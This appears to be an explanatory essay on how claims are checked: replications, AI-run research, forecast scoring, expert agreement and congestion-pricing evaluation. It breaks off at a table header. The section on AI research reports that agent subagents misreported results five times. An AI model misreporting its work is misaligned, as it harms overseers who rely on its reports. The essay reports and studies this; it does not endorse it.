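The easiest check is to run the original analysis again on the original data. If the data and code have been shared, this may take only minutes on a computer. It catches errors in calculation, but a false positive would reappear unchanged. Trying other reasonable analyses of the same data takes more work and shows whether the result depends on one particular choice. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the SCORE project, which involved 865 researchers, examined both of these checks and replication.

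New data take much longer to get. The psychology project took 270 authors and about three years. In cancer biology, seven years passed between the first articles and the final results, as Rodgers and Collings note in *What have we learned?* (2021). The Brazilian project had a grant of about $275,000 to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in at least three laboratories each, according to the Serrapilheira Institute's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*. That is at most about $1,500 per replication, which presumably leaves out most salaries and equipment. The team had excluded experiments that would cost more than about $1,300 each. It expected results in 2021 but did not finish until 2024, after pandemic closures and late deliveries.

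A phase 3 trial, the large test that a new drug normally has to pass before approval, involves hundreds or thousands of patients, takes years and costs millions of dollars, sometimes hundreds of millions. Prevention trials can take even longer, as the 8.1-year diet study did. Skipping a cheaper check beforehand can therefore waste a lot of money. Errington and colleagues describe how the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in mice. Earlier mouse studies had reported benefits, but the institute found none. Eight of the drugs had also failed in clinical trials with thousands of participants.

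In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare early cancer research to a diagnostic test that selects treatments for human trials. The replication project suggests that this test lets through many findings that don't hold up, but nobody knows how often it discards treatments that would work. A stricter test would discard more of those, so the project's results don't imply that laboratories should demand near-certainty before every trial.

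### Checking research done by AI

The usual checks on AI-made research are each incomplete. A benchmark can measure whether an AI system improved a known quantity, but not whether it asked a sensible question. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences can test open-ended work, but reviewers are overworked and inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

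In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different check, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

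The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticized the choice of data, the writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. It tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such method could exist. The agent mistook failure in a weak test for a refutation, though it still had more than four days to run stronger tests.

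Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents faked results. Subagents, which did parts of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It is unknown whether that reviewer was a good checker, because it saw no good papers.

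A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar failures. Still, the evidence comes from two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were reviewing, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some members of the core team are also known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The grades measure whether the work deserved publication, not whether its findings would replicate. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

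*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports better results from fields that depend less on experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

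Some of the agents' results already have machine-checked proofs. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, and nobody has run them yet.

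## Forecasts scored after the event

A forecast has only one outcome, because an event such as an election can't be rerun the way a biologist can repeat an experiment. We can learn very little about a probability from one outcome, which can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives Oslo a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, she may still have been right, because dry days should follow three in ten such forecasts.

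A long record is much more informative. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the record supports her forecasts. If it rains on only 40, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. If her forecasts were right and the days were independent, the chance of so few rainy days would be far below one in a million.

### The Brier score

The most common way to score such a record is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

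The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score they expect is

$$\begin{aligned}q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2&=p^2-2pq+q\\&=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

Only the first term of the last line depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Some other formulas that look reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that several papers on AI forecasting report accuracy anyway. The logarithmic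 score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

Here are two forecasters scored on three events:

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ana's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Oslo tomorrow | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
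| The central bank raises interest rates | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| The mayor wins reelection | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.163 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer than Ana on two of the three events, but his confident mistake about the mayor made his average worse than if he had said 50% every time. If the mayor had won, Ben would have averaged 0.005 and Ana 0.097. Three events are too few to tell who is better.

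Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of winning a contest. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. Someone who answers 50% to every question is sure to score 0.25. Someone who answers as if one candidate were certain to win will score either 0 or 1. Their average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but they will beat a field of honest forecasters half of the time. Paleka and Goel's team quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. When developers compare many AI systems on one set of related questions, the top system may likewise have come first because of a lucky bet.

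### Calibration and telling events apart

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Paleka and Goel's team imagines 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the cardinals. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are clearly more useful. They also have a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Her calibration looks poor partly because we are looking at only one election. If front-runners like hers won half of all papal elections, her 10% forecasts would be right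 on average.

The second forecaster is better at *discrimination*, which means telling likely events from unlikely ones. This skill is a large part of what distinguishes *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters were as good at discrimination 300 days before an event as ordinary forecasters were 60 days before.

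Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and predicts it every time, scores 0.25 on average for events that happen 50% of the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Perfect foresight about the rarer events would therefore improve the score by only 0.0475, less than half the improvement from lowering 0.25 to 0.15 on the more common ones.

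### How many questions it takes

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081. How many questions does it take to detect a difference of 0.02? Suppose both forecasters answer the same questions, and the differences between their scores on each question have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average difference over *n* independent questions then has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is about two standard errors from zero, so

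$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.2}{0.02}\right)^2=400$$

Even with 400 questions, a true difference of 0.02 would reach significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching significance requires about 800 questions. If the true difference is 0.01, both cases require four times as many questions.

Real tournaments are often much smaller. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The Pros won by an average of 1.25 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, this is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50.6% chance and giving it a 50% chance. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). With the same variation between questions, a lead that small would reach two standard errors only after about 850 questions.

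The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. About half the questions in an early count of ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, came from a single database of armed conflicts. If fighting spreads across a region, many of those questions may resolve the same way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

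### When the outcome can't settle the score

The most obvious limitation is delay. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on these, but that doesn't show they are equally good at forecasting long-term risks.

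The institute also surveys experts about AI. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one set of problems by the time the institute published these forecasts. The best score for 2026 won't be final until the year ends, but it can't be lower than 33%, so the median forecast for 2026 was much too low.

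This is only one miss, and a reader pointed out that the set had just 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The institute had earlier found that forecasters underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close for four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low for the fifth.

Some questions have no clear answer. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, including one of the 100 questions for the Pros, which was too ambiguous to resolve. Other questions are resolved incorrectly. Paleka and Goel's team cites repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolved questions. Such errors give forecasters a slight incentive to misstate their beliefs. If 3% of outcomes are recorded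 the wrong way round, someone who is certain of an event will score best on average by saying 97%, because the score depends on the recorded outcome.

Researchers who don't want to wait can test an AI system on past events, a method called *backtesting*. But choosing questions because they have already resolved can give away the answer. Suppose somebody had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest run in 2025 included that question, the answer had to be no, because nobody could yet know that it was yes. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason. Another problem is that questions people write afterward from news reports can be oddly specific. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

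An AI system may also have seen the answers. Search engines can restrict results to a past period, but not reliably. Paleka and Goel's team searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page is old, the search engine may rank them using later information.

To detect answers that leaked into a model's training data, researchers usually compare its scores on events before and after the cutoff, the date when that data ends. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoff. The models can't have memorized these answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, the same pattern that leakage would produce. This is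 probably because their knowledge was less out of date for the earlier questions, which made those easier to predict. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the answers.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort the score a lot. Without leaked information, a model that gives a 60% probability to an event that happened gets a Brier score of 0.16, where 0 is perfect. If a leak raises the forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

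Forecasts on conditional questions may never be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of whether a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, prediction markets have to refund the bets, and nobody finds out who was right. The same is true of forecasts about policies that no government adopts. Even if the Democrats win and the market crashes, the victory may not have caused the crash. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

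### Checks that don't have to wait

Forecasts can contradict each other before the outcome is known. If someone gives both the Democrat and the Republican a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor could sell them a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They tested language models on ten logical rules and compared the results with the models' Brier scores after the events resolved.

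How well consistency predicted accuracy depended heavily on the rule. One rule is that the probability of *A*, multiplied by the probability of *B* given *A*, must equal the probability of both. Inconsistency on this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. For the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. On the news-based questions, then, models that followed the simplest rule more consistently tended to be less accurate.

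Inconsistency across all ten rules together had correlations with Brier scores of between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55, so part of what consistency checks detect is probably that better models are better at most things. The sample of models was small. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks without knowing anything about the questions.

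Paleka and Sudhir's team also tried to improve a model by forcing its forecasts to agree with each other. The model became more consistent on the rules they used, but not reliably more accurate.

A year later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) described the logical consistency of most models it tested as largely mature. That was too optimistic, at least for systems that answer each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself. They compared several ways of fixing this (for both measures, a reduction is an improvement):

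| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Combining ten runs of the same forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjusting the numbers to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

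The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some. A consistency check can show that two forecasts can't both be right, but forecasts that pass it can still all be wrong. The trained model's advantage came mainly from reading the reasoning, since the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7% without the reasoning.

Another shortcut is to score forecasters by how close they come to other people's forecasts. Copying the crowd then earns a perfect score, and anyone who knows better than the crowd loses points. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, describes a prompt that developers tuned to bring an AI model's forecasts close to those of Metaculus users. The tuned prompt beat the ordinary one on that measure, but in a live tournament scored on real outcomes, it earned 2.76 points per question and the ordinary prompt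 earned 4.71. Comparison with the crowd may still expose a very bad forecaster, but it is little help in judging systems that are about as good as the crowd.

### AI forecasters in 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, the Metaculus Pros beat the best AI systems by 20 points per question, a highly significant difference. By spring 2026, their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. When Metaculus ranked people and systems individually, nine of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every AI system.

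In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values around 0.15. The tests didn't detect a difference, but that doesn't show there is none. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

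Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term.

Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, found that the superforecasters' result on these questions is based on only 57 that have resolved. Cassi's system was ahead by about 0.005 after an adjustment for difficulty. If the score differences again have a standard deviation of 0.2, confirming a lead that small would take about 6,400 shared questions.

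Dominus also points out that both the people and many of the systems could see the market's forecast, about ten days old, when they answered. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying that forecast would have done. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, parity therefore means that both beat the market by a similar small amount, if at all.

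On September 5, 2026, an AI system became the first to win one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the tournament by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, cautioned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only about four months.

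Together, the results make it likely that the best AI systems now match top human forecasters on clear, short-term questions. Nobody knows whether they do so on questions that take several years to resolve, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record on them.

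## Expert judgment as a checker

No later event settles whether a doctor explained a diagnosis clearly or a lawyer wrote a sound memo, as one does for most forecasts. People check such work by asking somebody with the same training, who can easily miss a mistake. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI systems in which a clinician wants to send home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of the face. The patient's chart also mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, so the cause could be a torn artery, which can lead to a stroke. A grader who read a tidy discharge note without the chart would probably pass it.

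Even when nobody knows the right answers, we can test expert graders by having two of them grade the same work and comparing their grades.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers each pass 70 of the same 100 memos, and their verdicts agree on 80. That sounds good, but they would often agree even if they passed memos at random. Both would pass a memo 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance,

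$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.52$$

The lawyers' agreement was about halfway between chance (a kappa of 0) and perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. In Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), people judged whether AI agents' work on freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, was as good as a human professional's. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, which the paper presents as high reliability. But only 2.5% of the best agent's projects passed, and two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the graders could recognize good work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best pass rate has since reached 15.8%. At that rate, 94.4% agreement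 would be impressive, with a kappa of about 0.8.

### How much experts agree

NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers didn't know that another committee had the same paper.

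OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work by an AI and a human professional, and said which was better or called it a tie. A comparison took over an hour on average. If one expert preferred the AI's work and another called it a tie, this counted as half an agreement. Mazeika's team also asked graders to pick the better of two AI deliverables or call it a tie.

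| Verdict | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a paper (NeurIPS 2014) | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Accept a paper (NeurIPS 2021) | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Flag a paper for ethics review (NeurIPS 2021) | 96% | 95% | 0.11 |
| AI's work or a professional's (GDPval) | 71% | About 56% | About 0.34 |
| One AI's work or another's (Remote Labor Index) | 57% | About 33% | About 0.35 |

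The last two kappas are rough because they assume the three possible verdicts were equally common. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable for their scores, which have a natural order, but the table uses a weighted version meant for such scores.

A kappa of about a third meant that, in 2021, one committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. The ethics flags were even less consistent. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. The raw agreement was 96% only because both sets left most papers unflagged.

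Some of the disagreement is harmless. If one committee narrowly accepts a paper and the other narrowly rejects it, they hardly differ, and counting these cases as agreement lowers the share of inconsistent decisions from 23% to 16%. The experiment may also have created some disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed more favorable. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

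### Why a panel can't rank finely

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyzed the scores from the 2014 conference, which they had organized. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, an offset for the reviewer's strictness, and a part that reflects only that reviewer's opinion of that paper. After they removed the offset, the shared and individual parts contributed about equally to the variation in scores, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on the conference's 10-point scale.

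Suppose two papers differ by half a point in their shared part. If three reviewers read each paper and their individual opinions are independent, the average scores will put the papers in the right order about 71% of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 28 reviewers per paper. Three reviewers can tell a strong paper from a weak one but can't reliably rank the 40th best paper above the 60th.

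Real panels are probably less precise than this. Under these assumptions, the average scores from two committees of three should correlate at 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare the observed correlation with a prediction of 0.50, which seems to be a mistake because 0.50 is the prediction for two single reviewers. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and influence one another. This would make their scores more alike than independent opinions, and averaging wouldn't remove the errors they share.

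Committees disagree more when they choose only the very best papers. In 2021 they also picked papers to highlight at the conference. One set of committees picked 29 of the 882 papers and the other picked 25, with 3 in common.

### Agreement doesn't show correctness

Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. They give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the longest reference lists, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. If errors are unavoidable, they suggest, some variation may be useful because it keeps one kind of good paper from always being rejected.

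They also counted citations seven years later as evidence of whether the reviewers were right. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. This is plausible but not certain, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations partly measure fashion.

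Experts who learned from the same textbooks can share the same mistakes. For much of the 20th century, doctors learned that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. A panel of specialists would have agreed, no matter how many were on it, until researchers showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was usually responsible.

Graders may also reward presentation. In GDPval, experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the professional's, the best result of any model. Claude did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text. However, the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, which may also explain the difference. Clients also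 care how a presentation looks, so preferring the better-looking document is an error only if its appearance hides worse work.

Tired or hurried graders can also be a problem. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, less confident and gave higher scores. This fits the idea that rushed reviewers are more lenient, but people who miss deadlines may differ in other ways. The graders in the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on projects that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours. That may have been enough time to judge the work when over a third of the deliverables were incomplete and many others wouldn't open.

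Better work is harder to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex. Eventually graders may not know enough to judge the work. In one of the finance tasks that Finley and colleagues describe, someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The only sign on the price screen is the currency code, which is "ZAr" (cents) instead of "ZAR" (rand). A grader who doesn't know the difference could check every sum in the report and find nothing wrong.

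### When the producer is good at persuading

A grader who can't check the work directly may have to rely on the producer's arguments for it. This is risky if the producer can make a wrong answer sound convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

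The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much additional money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

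AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

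Feeling convinced is therefore weak evidence for a judge who has only the arguments to go on. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. If a persuasive producer raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the judge accepts more right answers, but acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The experiments don't show that this happens to expert judges. The participants were members of the public discussing policies, and moving toward a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody had asked them to find errors, and they heard from only one side. A doctor with a patient's test results, or a judge who hears both parties, is in a much better position. The persuaders were also strangers writing text messages, so the results may not apply to a trusted colleague or a conversation in person. AI's effect also faded,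 from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for checking, since a persuader may only have to convince a judge on the day of the verdict.

### What improves a panel

*Blind grading* hides who produced the work, so reputation or distrust of AI can't affect the verdict. It is hard to do completely. OpenAI removed model names from the files in GDPval, but Grok's output sometimes included its own name, and Claude's was often in the first person.

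*Independent votes* keep one confident grader from swaying the rest. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Discussion may add less than people expect. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterward. But a simple majority can discard the most valuable verdict. In some cases where the committees disagreed, one had found a faulty proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. Graders should vote first and then compare reasons, because one grader who can point to a real error should outweigh two who didn't see it.

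*Access to sources* lets graders check claims instead of judging how plausible they sound. The patient's neck pain is in the chart, and the currency code is on the price screen. Even the most skilled grader could not infer either from a well-written summary.

*Feedback on past verdicts* shows graders which of their judgments were wrong. Another expert's opinion is a poor substitute. When NeurIPS showed senior reviewers that a second committee had reached the opposite verdict on a paper, they conceded in only 7% of responses that the other committee was right. They stood by their own decision in 45% and called the paper borderline in the rest. An outcome is harder to dismiss, but some professions see outcomes far more often than others. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. A radiologist who suspects a tumor may get a biopsy result within weeks, while an emergency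 doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened. A lawyer who drafts a contract learns whether a clause holds up only if somebody goes to court over it.

Feedback is often one-sided as well. A bank finds out which approved borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can therefore learn to make fewer false passes, but it can't see its false rejections.

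## Policy and ethical questions: no right answer, or no affordable check?

A bank could find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them, but it would lose money on those who didn't. The answer exists and the bank knows how to get it, but the check costs too much. This is one of three reasons why a question may have no working checker:

- *Nobody pays for the check.* A government could find out whether starting school an hour later raises people's earnings at age 40. It would have to assign start times to a thousand schools at random and wait about 30 years.
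- *Nobody can find out.* At noon on July 14, 1789, the number of birds in the air over Paris was either even or odd, but no evidence of it survives.
- *There is nothing to find out.* Chocolate ice cream may be more popular than vanilla, but most people would deny that there is a further fact about which is better.

The three cases look alike because in each of them people can disagree without anything settling the matter. But money helps only in the first, and in the third it would be a mistake to look for a better checker. Policy questions are hard to classify partly because a single question can involve more than one case.

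### One toll, three questions

In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan below 60th Street. A car pays $9 a day during peak hours, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*. Should a city do this?

Part of the answer is what happened after New York City introduced congestion pricing. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* (2026) gives the official figures for the first year. Traffic in the zone fell by 11%, 27 million fewer vehicles entered, and the toll raised more than $550 million for public transportation.

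Another part is what would have happened without the toll. Traffic might have fallen anyway because more people worked from home, or risen because the economy grew. The effect of the toll on average speed, for example, is

$$\text{effect}=Y_{\text{toll}}-Y_{\text{no toll}}$$

where both terms are speeds in the same city in the same year. Nobody can run 2025 again without the toll, so nobody will ever observe the second term. The same goes for every alternative the city didn't try, such as a $20 toll or twice as many bus lanes.

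Even someone who knew all these numbers would still have to make a value judgment about whether faster trips are worth $9 and whether it is fair to charge a cleaner and a banker the same amount.

### Estimating the unobserved alternative

A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of a toll over many cities, though it can't recover the missing number for any one of them. Suppose 200 cities agreed to toss a coin, and the 100 that got heads introduced a toll. Apart from the toll, the two groups would differ only by chance, so the difference between their average speeds would estimate the toll's average effect. This would be a way to check claims about that effect, but nobody has run such a trial, because each city would have to give up control over its own roads.

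Researchers usually have to rely on *natural experiments*, in which a law, a date or a boundary exposes some places to a policy and not others. The simplest method is *difference-in-differences*. If speeds in New York rose from 8 to 9 miles per hour while speeds in similar cities rose from 12 to 12.2, the estimated effect is (9 − 8) − (12.2 − 12) = 0.8 miles per hour. This assumes that without the toll, speeds in New York would have changed by the same amount as in the other cities. A *synthetic control* makes the assumption more plausible by replacing the other cities' simple average with a weighted average that closely tracked New York's speeds before the toll.

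*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method to Google Maps data. It estimates that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%, with little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of people visiting. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated the gain in speed at 15%.

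A policy's measured effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, used mobile-phone data to count visits to Manhattan. Compared with neighborhoods 5 to 15 km away, visits to Manhattan seemed to fall by 6.46%. But some people who stopped going to Manhattan went to those neighborhoods instead, so the comparison counts their trips twice, once as a loss and once as a gain elsewhere. When Joseph and colleagues chose comparison areas with few travel links to Manhattan, they found no significant change in total visits, although visits to stores fell by 8.54%. They invented the second method, so they aren't neutral about it. However, Cook and colleagues also found little change in visits, using a method with different weaknesses.

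Estimates of the effect on air quality differ much more. Smart Cities Dive reports on a Cornell University study, and Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) describes a newer one. The NYC Health Department published its own study, *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*.

| Study | Period | Fine particles in the zone, compared with the estimate for no toll |
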